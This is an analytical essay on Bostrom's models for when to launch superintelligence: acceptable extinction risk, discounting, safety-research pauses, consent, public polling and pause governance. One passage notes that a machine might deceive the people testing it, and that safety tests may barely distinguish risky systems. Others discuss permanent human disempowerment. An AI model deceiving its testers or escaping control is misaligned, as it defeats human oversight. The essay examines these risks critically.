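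Bostrom isn't recommending a 97% risk. The rule counts only people who are already alive, and he says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The choice between now and never also leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer.

Bostrom thinks most people would refuse a gamble at these odds even for themselves. He gives the example of a coin toss in which heads doubles the years someone has left and tails kills her immediately. By his rule, the toss is exactly fair, but one reason to refuse it is that the next forty years may matter more to her than the forty after that. Someone with young children may care more about seeing them grow up than about anything she might do in the year 3000.

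In his later models, Bostrom lets additional years count for less and tries discounting the future by 3% a year. If we apply that discount to the simple rule, the 40 years are worth about 18 and the 1,400 years about 33, so the limit falls from 97% to 44%. Jones got 25% from nearly the same calculation, but with a much shorter life and a lower discount rate.

Many philosophers think it is irrational for people to care less about a year of their own lives just because it is further away. But people have a better reason to give less weight to years several centuries away if they doubt, as Williams did, that they would still be recognisably themselves by then.

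### Adding dependence and lost meaning

Some of the losses critics fear would make later life worse but not shorter, which would lower the weight q₁ in Bostrom's rule. Health researchers often find such weights by asking people how much time they would give up for a better life. We could ask a nurse who loves her work whether she would rather have 40 more years of her current life or a longer life of comfort in which nobody needed her. If she thought 50 years of comfort would be as good as 40 years of her current life, the weight would be 40/50, or 0.8.

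The table applies Bostrom's rule to several weights. The weights below 1 are illustrations, not his estimates. The last column uses his example of a much smaller medical advance, which extends remaining life from 40 years to only 60.

| Quality of later life, compared with now | Highest acceptable risk if life lasts 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if life lasts 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 97% | 33% |
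| Four-fifths | 96% | 17% |
| Two-thirds | 96% | 0% |
| Half | 94% | Not worth it even if safe |

If people live for 1,400 years, lost meaning makes almost no difference to the acceptable risk. A perfectly safe launch would be worthwhile unless later life were less than one thirty-fifth as good as life now. With the smaller gain, a moderate loss of purpose or freedom halves the acceptable risk, and a loss of one-third removes the case for taking any risk. How much weight we give to dependence and meaning therefore rests heavily on a medical forecast that nobody can yet test.

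Averaging the two forecasts doesn't solve the problem, because most of the average can come from the less likely one. If there is a 10% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 90% chance of living for 60, the average is 194 years, and 140 of those come from the less likely forecast. At equal quality of life, the gains could then justify an extinction risk of up to 79%.

Some evidence suggests that people value time even when their lives are hard. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year in exchange for excellent health. Those patients gave their present lives at least eleven-twelfths the weight of lives in excellent health. Relatives who answered for the patients thought they would give up more. Healthy, busy people may likewise overestimate how bad a life without necessary work would be. But the patients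 were judging lives they were already living, which the nurse can't do.

Dependence could also make life shorter, and under Bostrom's rule that matters much more. Growiec and Prettner describe a world that depends on AI as completely as Forster's characters depend on their Machine. If the AI stopped working, people might have to rebuild with primitive tools while fighting over what was left.

If a society like this had a 1% chance each year of a breakdown that killed everyone, life expectancy would fall from 1,400 years to about 93, and the highest acceptable risk at launch would fall from 97% to 57%. By contrast, halving the quality of a 1,400-year life would lower that maximum by only three percentage points. So someone who wants very long lives should worry a lot about the society's fragility, even if she doesn't care about lost skills or meaning.

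### What the weights leave out

The rule adds up each person's years and ignores much of what people want. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers behind the idea of gradual disempowerment, objects that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. A grandfather might refuse a gamble that was good for him because it put his granddaughter at risk. Bostrom agrees that people have such wishes, but points out that they can count for or against the gamble, since a granddaughter may want her grandfather to live long enough for the cure. He also says the person-affecting view may be part of the truth, but he doesn't think it is the whole truth.

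A more basic objection is that some losses can't be made up by adding more of something else. The philosopher Roger Crisp imagines a soul who can choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who died at 77, and the life of an oyster, which has only a faint, steady pleasure but can last as long as the soul likes. If we value a life by multiplying its years by a positive weight, a long enough oyster life is better than Haydn's. Most people would choose to be Haydn, and many would do so however long the oyster lived.

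John Stuart Mill gave a reason for this in 1861. He thought people who know both higher and lower pleasures wouldn't give up the higher kind for any amount of the lower. If autonomy or achievement is like a higher pleasure, no number of contented years could compensate for losing it, and the weights in the table are a mistake.

This view has an awkward consequence. Suppose Haydn could live twice as long if his music were very slightly worse. That seems a good bargain, and so might the next one like it, but after enough of them he would be living much like an oyster. To avoid this, Mill's defenders must say that at some point a tiny loss of quality outweighs any number of extra years, and that point is hard to locate. People also accept small risks to their freedom for ordinary benefits. A driver risks brain damage to visit a friend, though she might not accept the damage itself for any number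 of visits. So even if a few losses are too great to make up for, people may reasonably accept a small chance of them.

The rule also requires positive weights, so it can't account for lives worse than death. Another commenter in the same discussion worries that whoever controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. Life-extending medicine could prolong that servitude for centuries.

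We can extend the rule by giving such a life a negative weight. Suppose there is no risk of extinction, but some chance of a 1,400-year life that is ten times as bad as an ordinary life is good. Launching would then be a bad bet if that chance were above about 9%. Nobody knows whether the true chance is close to 9%, but counting only deaths would leave this risk out.

A permanent loss of control that leaves people comfortable is also hard to classify. By the usual definition, it is an existential catastrophe if it drastically reduces what humanity could have become, so it belongs with the risk, x. But the people living through it would be alive and perhaps happy, which suggests that it belongs with the quality of life, q₁.

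Whether we count permanent loss of control as equal to extinction can decide whether launching is the better bet. Suppose a launch carries a 2% risk of extinction and a 40% risk of permanently losing control, and that a surviving person can expect to live for 60 years instead of 40. If life without control is four-fifths as good, the average outcome is worth 54 years, which is better than the 40 expected without a launch. If we count the loss of control as equal to extinction, the average is worth only about 35 years, which is worse. Growiec and Prettner include permanent disempowerment in their definition of doom, and their calculations give it the same value as death. Putting Grace's survey figures into Jones's model would also treat disempowerment as death, because her question covered both outcomes and his model counts only deaths.

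If the loss of control is permanent, people also can't reverse it after learning that they gave it the wrong weight. A woman who expected life without control to be four-fifths as good as life with it, and then hated it, could not get control back.

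## Would it be better to wait, and who may decide?

Many people who oppose launching superintelligence now would accept it later if it were safer. Bostrom points out that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, seem to favour building it eventually. But about 62 million people die every year, so after a long delay, superintelligence would come too late for most people now alive. In the later models of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out how long people alive today should wait if each year of delay makes the launch safer.

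### What a year of waiting buys

Bostrom keeps the lifespans from his go/no-go rule, 40 more years without a launch and 1,400 after a successful one, and adds safety research, which cuts the chance of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. If the chance is 50% today and research cuts it by a tenth each year, it falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. A person's life expectancy is then

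E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

Here t is the number of years until the launch, p₀ is today's chance of catastrophe, and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ before the launch (1/40) and m₁ after it (1/1,400). The part before the plus sign is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The part after it is her chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the length of life that follows.

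Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Waiting saves more life than it loses only above that level, where a year of research removes more danger than a year of ordinary deaths adds. The waiting times in this table are Bostrom's, and the second column follows from his formula.

| Yearly cut in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
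|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The case for an early launch is stronger when safety research is either very slow or very fast. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, most people now alive will die before the launch becomes much safer, so they gain little by waiting. If it cuts the risk by 90% a year, waiting two years is enough. Long waits make sense only when the danger starts high and research is slow but still useful.

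The risks at launch, in the second column, are more troubling than the waiting times. When research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, people who want the longest expected life should launch while there is still almost a one-in-five chance that everyone will die.

### Impatience and caution

Bostrom then discounts the future by 3% a year, which favors waiting because the centuries after a launch count for much less. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years. If the risk never falls, people should never launch. If research halves the risk each year, the discount hardly matters, and the best wait is still 3.9 years.

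If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the 29-year wait disappears again. A large enough improvement reverses the effect of discounting, because impatient people don't want to postpone the better life. But people have to survive the launch to enjoy that life, so no improvement is large enough to justify launching regardless of the risk. With the 3% discount and a 10% yearly cut in risk, it is worth waiting as long as the risk is above about 34%, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good.

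Bostrom also allows for people who value each extra year less than the one before. In his middle case, doubling the length of a life makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would refuse his life-or-death coin toss. When life after the launch is twice as good and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this lengthens the best wait from 6.7 years to 8.4. The risk at launch would still be about 21%.

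This form of caution is mild, since without discounting it would lower the limit in the go/no-go rule only from 97% to about 93%. Bostrom takes the figure from health economics, which studies how people value ordinary lifespans, so it is a weak guide to how they would value a thousand extra years.

### Pausing with the machine already built

In the model so far, safety research advances at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would advance fastest just after engineers had built a machine capable of superintelligence, because researchers could study the real system and use it in their work. They would solve the easiest problems first, and progress would then slow.

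In one of Bostrom's examples, research cuts the risk by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. A risk of 20% would fall to about 14% in less than four months and to about 10% after 1.3 years. Five more years would only bring it down to about 8%. He calculates that people should launch after 1.3 years in this case, after less than four months if the risk started at 5%, and after a little over six years if it started at 80%.

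This is why Bostrom favours building the machine quickly and then pausing before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the machine is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, but people could instead build it immediately, he calculates that they should do so, pause for 1.3 years, and then launch it. The launch would come 3.7 years before the machine would otherwise have existed.

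Bostrom's advice depends on his assumption about when safety research is most productive. Researchers would probably learn more from a real machine than from guesses about one. But they would have to keep it contained while they studied it, stop anyone from stealing a copy, and hope that no rival launched first. If the machine could deceive the people testing it, studying it might help them much less than he assumes.

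Bostrom also models safety tests in which a machine with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails a fifth of the time and one with a 10% chance fails a tenth of the time, so passing a test does little to distinguish them. Testing still helps people decide when to launch. In one example, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and lowers the average risk from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. He stresses that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to delay when the machine fails.

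Better medicine would also push back the best time to launch. If researchers found a treatment for ageing without superintelligence, and it reduced everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could wait for safer machines without losing many lives. In the example with the 1.3-year pause, where the risk from launching starts at 50%, the treatment would lengthen the best pause to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 if people discounted the future by only 1.5% a year.

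Critics complained that Bostrom gives no estimate of how likely such a treatment is, although his case for haste depends on people having no other way to avoid death. The missing estimate seems a serious gap, because limited AI systems might help find treatments without the dangers of a full launch. Bostrom agreed that progress in medicine or in preserving the bodies of the dead for later revival would be a reason to wait longer.

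### Counting later generations

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. By Bostrom's formula, people now alive do best if the launch comes after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. They would then live an average of 774 more years. Waiting until the risk fell to 1% would take 76 years. About 85% of people now alive would be dead by then, and the average for everyone now alive would fall to 240 more years, though later generations would be far safer.

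On the impersonal view, the longer wait is much better. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years. He argued that even a short delay would prevent an enormous number of good lives, because stars are burning energy that people could have used. But the universe will be habitable for billions of years, so a delay uses up only a tiny fraction of that time, while extinction would lose all of it.

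His 2026 paper differs from the 2003 paper in which view it explores at length, though some readers thought he had changed his mind. The 2003 paper had already considered the person-affecting view and concluded that it gave more weight to speed, since people now alive can benefit only if the technology arrives in time. The 2026 paper focuses on that view and leaves the impersonal view for later work that he said he might never do.

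The impersonal view doesn't always favour waiting. A superintelligence might prevent other disasters, such as a war or an engineered plague, and a delay would leave humanity exposed to them for longer. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk only if the danger from AI is high compared with all the other dangers.

A small change to Bostrom's model shows how much the best launch date depends on the aim. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and research cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year. Humanity's chance of surviving is then highest if the launch happens when the risk from AI has fallen to about 0.9%. Starting from 50%, that takes about 38 years, compared with 9.4 years for people who want to maximise their own life expectancy.

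Binder (2021) built a similar model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to gamble on a risk of a few per cent. Selfish people who wanted to survive would accept even more risk. Binder therefore warned that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. A company that was waiting because its machine was too dangerous might use better techniques to launch sooner, even if humanity would be safer if the company kept waiting.

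Most people fall somewhere between the two views, and even a modest concern for later generations makes Bostrom's case for haste much weaker. Suppose people now alive would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect those generations. In the example where the risk falls by 5% a year, they could then wait about 22 years instead of nine, which would cut the risk at launch from 32% to about 16%.

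### Why extinction would be bad

Suppose a superintelligence persuaded everyone, by honest argument, not to have children, and the last person died 120 years later. Nobody would have died early or against their will. The philosopher Jan Narveson thought people had no duty to keep the species going, so on his view this might not be bad. Henry Sidgwick, who wanted to maximise total happiness, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes" in *The Methods of Ethics*.

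Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that killed 99% of people, and a war that killed everyone. Most people would probably say the greater difference is between peace and the smaller war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors of the smaller war could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years.

People who don't count the happiness of possible descendants may still think extinction would be a special loss. Scheffler argues that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last, and extinction would end singing, joking and family celebrations and leave scientific theories unfinished. The last people might also suffer in a way that victims of other disasters do not, because they would know that nobody could carry on what they cared about.

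David Benatar holds that coming into existence is always a harm, and that it would be better if there were no people. But he rejects killing people to bring this about, and thinks they should stop having children instead. So philosophers who disagree about whether an empty world would be bad can still agree that it would be terrible for a machine to kill eight billion people. One can therefore oppose a reckless launch without special concern for the distant future.

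Two people who both say that humanity must survive may also want very different things, because "humanity" has more than one meaning. Some writers use it for any intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include a superintelligence that had killed every human being.

### The people who can't wait

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or unhappy should generally want an earlier launch than people who are safe and comfortable. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. By his formula, a woman who expects to live another eight years would maximise her life expectancy by launching immediately. A man who expects to live another 60 years would maximise his by waiting almost 13 years, until the risk was 13%, but by then the woman would have only about a one-in-five chance of still being alive.

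If society gives extra weight to the people who are worst off, as many philosophers think it should, the best time to launch moves closer to the time that is best for her. Someone might reply that she has already had a full life, and that people gain little after 70. That would favour a longer wait, because the young have the most to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom thinks this reply confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. If medicine restored her health and her friends could live on too, she might have as much reason to want another year as anyone else.

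Poor people would gain the most only if they received the treatments. A farmer in Malawi might face the same risk of extinction as a billionaire in California but get the treatments decades later, or never. In Bostrom's model, everyone gets the longer life as soon as a launch succeeds. Without a plan to share the benefits, it is hard to justify haste by the farmer's poverty.

### Must people agree to the risk?

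In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never discusses consent. A surgeon who thinks an operation is in a patient's interest still needs the patient's consent. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks the builders of superintelligence should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

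Bostrom's comparison with surgery faces a strong objection. A heart patient risks only his own life and can refuse the operation, whereas a company that launches a superintelligence risks the lives of people who would have refused. The old and the sick have the most to gain, but that doesn't solve this problem. A dying woman may have good reason to accept a 50% risk of death for herself, but that doesn't entitle her, or a company claiming to help her, to impose it on her neighbour's children.

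She could reply that nobody asked her to agree to a delay either. If the launch would have saved her, she will die because of the delay. Her objection matters because a majority that votes to wait may be young and healthy. But people's claim not to have their lives put at risk by others is usually stronger than their claim to have others take deadly risks for their benefit. A man who needs a new drug can't force his neighbours to join a dangerous trial of it.

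A majority's agreement to launch may be necessary without being enough, because 51% of people would be risking the lives of the other 49% and of children who couldn't vote. If people refuse now, those still alive in ten years can change their minds, but nobody could reverse a launch that killed everyone.

Agreement also means little unless people understand the risk, and well-known researchers' estimates of it range from almost zero to near certainty. A patient whose surgeons disagreed this much could hardly give informed consent to an operation. Most people would want the surgeons to find out more before operating, unless the patient was likely to die in the meantime.

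Ordinary people can judge a technical risk if they have time and help. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, in which scientists combine genes from different organisms. It appointed a board of residents who weren't scientists in the field. They heard from experts on both sides for several months, then recommended allowing the research under safety rules somewhat stricter than the national ones. But this was one city whose council could enforce its decision, and no institution can ask the whole world about superintelligence and then enforce the answer.

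### Wishes the model leaves out

Haggstrom also thinks Bostrom misjudges what people want. He suggests that the average person, if asked, would accept less than a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey, but there is some evidence that many people don't want very long lives. When the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults in 2013 about treatments that would let people live to at least 120, 56% said they wouldn't want them, and 38% said they would. Some who refused may have imagined decades of frailty, although the question described treatments that slowed ageing.

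Some of Bostrom's calculations favour an immediate launch even at a 95% risk, which Haggstrom notes with alarm. They do so only when safety research makes no progress. At any other rate of progress in Bostrom's basic model, people facing a risk that high should wait, although sometimes only for a year or two.

Bostrom thinks that people's wishes for their families, which can favour either waiting or haste, roughly cancel out. That might be true if people only wanted their relatives to live longer. But if a grandmother wants her family to continue for centuries, her grandchildren's wish to save her does not cancel that out.

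In an online discussion of the paper, one critic compared Bostrom's model to advice for someone who wants to live and doesn't care whom he kills. Bostrom replied that governments already act mostly for their living citizens, spending far more on present needs than on long-term problems such as nuclear waste, and often leaving debts to their successors. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. This seems right, since a couple who save little for their grandchildren would still be horrified to learn that the world would end the day after they died.

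Bostrom's go/no-go rule, like Jones's model, treats a 10% chance of killing everyone as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Another critic pointed out that the rule could therefore justify killing 97% of people to give the other 3% very long lives, which almost everyone would call monstrous.

Bostrom replied that killing people may be worse than allowing technology to advance, even if the same number die, and that such a plan would have extremely unequal results. This is a fair defence of the model, but it also limits what the model can prove, because if it matters morally how people die, and not just how many, we can't use a calculation of life expectancy to determine whether anyone is allowed to launch.

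### What people say they want

In June 2025, Pew asked 5,023 American adults whether greater use of AI would make people better or worse at several things. Some 53% said it would make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16% said better. For forming meaningful relationships, 50% said worse and 5% said better. About six in ten adults under 30 expected creative thinking to suffer, compared with about four in ten people aged 65 or over. These answers reflect people's fears about ordinary AI, so we can't tell from them how much risk anyone would accept for a cure for ageing.

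Other polls have asked about speed. In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, asked 3,128 adults to choose between two policies. Eighty percent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Support for slowing down may be lower than 80%, because some people probably chose the rules to protect their privacy.

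The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, asked 2,000 American adults that autumn about AI that could outperform humans. It reported that 64% thought either that nobody should develop such AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. Bostrom's advice to pause before launching might satisfy some of the people who want proof of safety first, though he would launch long before anyone had that proof.

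Americans are also unusually worried. In a Pew survey of 25 countries published in October 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with a median of 34% across the countries. The survey didn't include China, but in a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of people in China said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, while only 39% of Americans agreed. Ipsos surveys people online, so its Chinese sample was probably richer and more urban than the country as a whole. Still, most people in the world might not give the same answer as most Americans.

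None of these polls amounts to the consent that Haggstrom demands. Respondents gave quick opinions without being told what experts think the risk is or who would receive the benefits. But the polls are evidence against the claim that the public has already agreed to a race.

### Who could slow it down?

Bostrom doesn't think anyone can just choose the best launch date, so he compares several ways of arranging a pause. He most favours having the leading company use its lead over its rivals to take extra care. No government has to enforce this, and the pause is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart. In his example of a 1.3-year pause after the machine is built, a lead of a few months would cover the first burst of safety research but not the whole pause.

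A government could impose a longer pause, but if it exempted national security work, dangerous work might move into military laboratories, where outsiders would know less about it. An international ban could prevent this if inspectors could enforce it everywhere, but the powers they would need could also help create a worldwide tyranny or make the ban very hard to end. Without strict enforcement, the work might continue in the least cooperative countries.

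Bostrom thinks a limited agreement is more promising. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle. Researchers could use that time to work on the most serious safety problems.

A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help more. If chips and programming methods kept improving during a pause, AI could advance suddenly afterwards. A pause meant to be short might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to someone who has decided to swim but keeps putting off getting into the cold water. The people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer another delay, while others died waiting.

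These dangers are plausible, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. Several are reasons to design a pause carefully rather than to reject one. Some also apply to the race itself, which can draw in the military and concentrate power even without a pause.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and there was "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio were among its signatories. The statement comes close to Haggstrom's demand for consent, though it doesn't say how to measure public support or whether that support must be worldwide.

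The American government was moving in the opposite direction. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President J. D. Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. In July, the administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. If the goal is to reach advanced AI before China does, a pause seems to give China an advantage unless China pauses too.

By November 2026, calls for a slowdown had grown louder, but METR estimated that progress at Anthropic over the previous year had been almost twice as fast as before. Faster research makes a voluntary pause harder. A company with a six-month lead at the old pace can pause for only three months to make its machine safer before a rival working twice as fast catches up.
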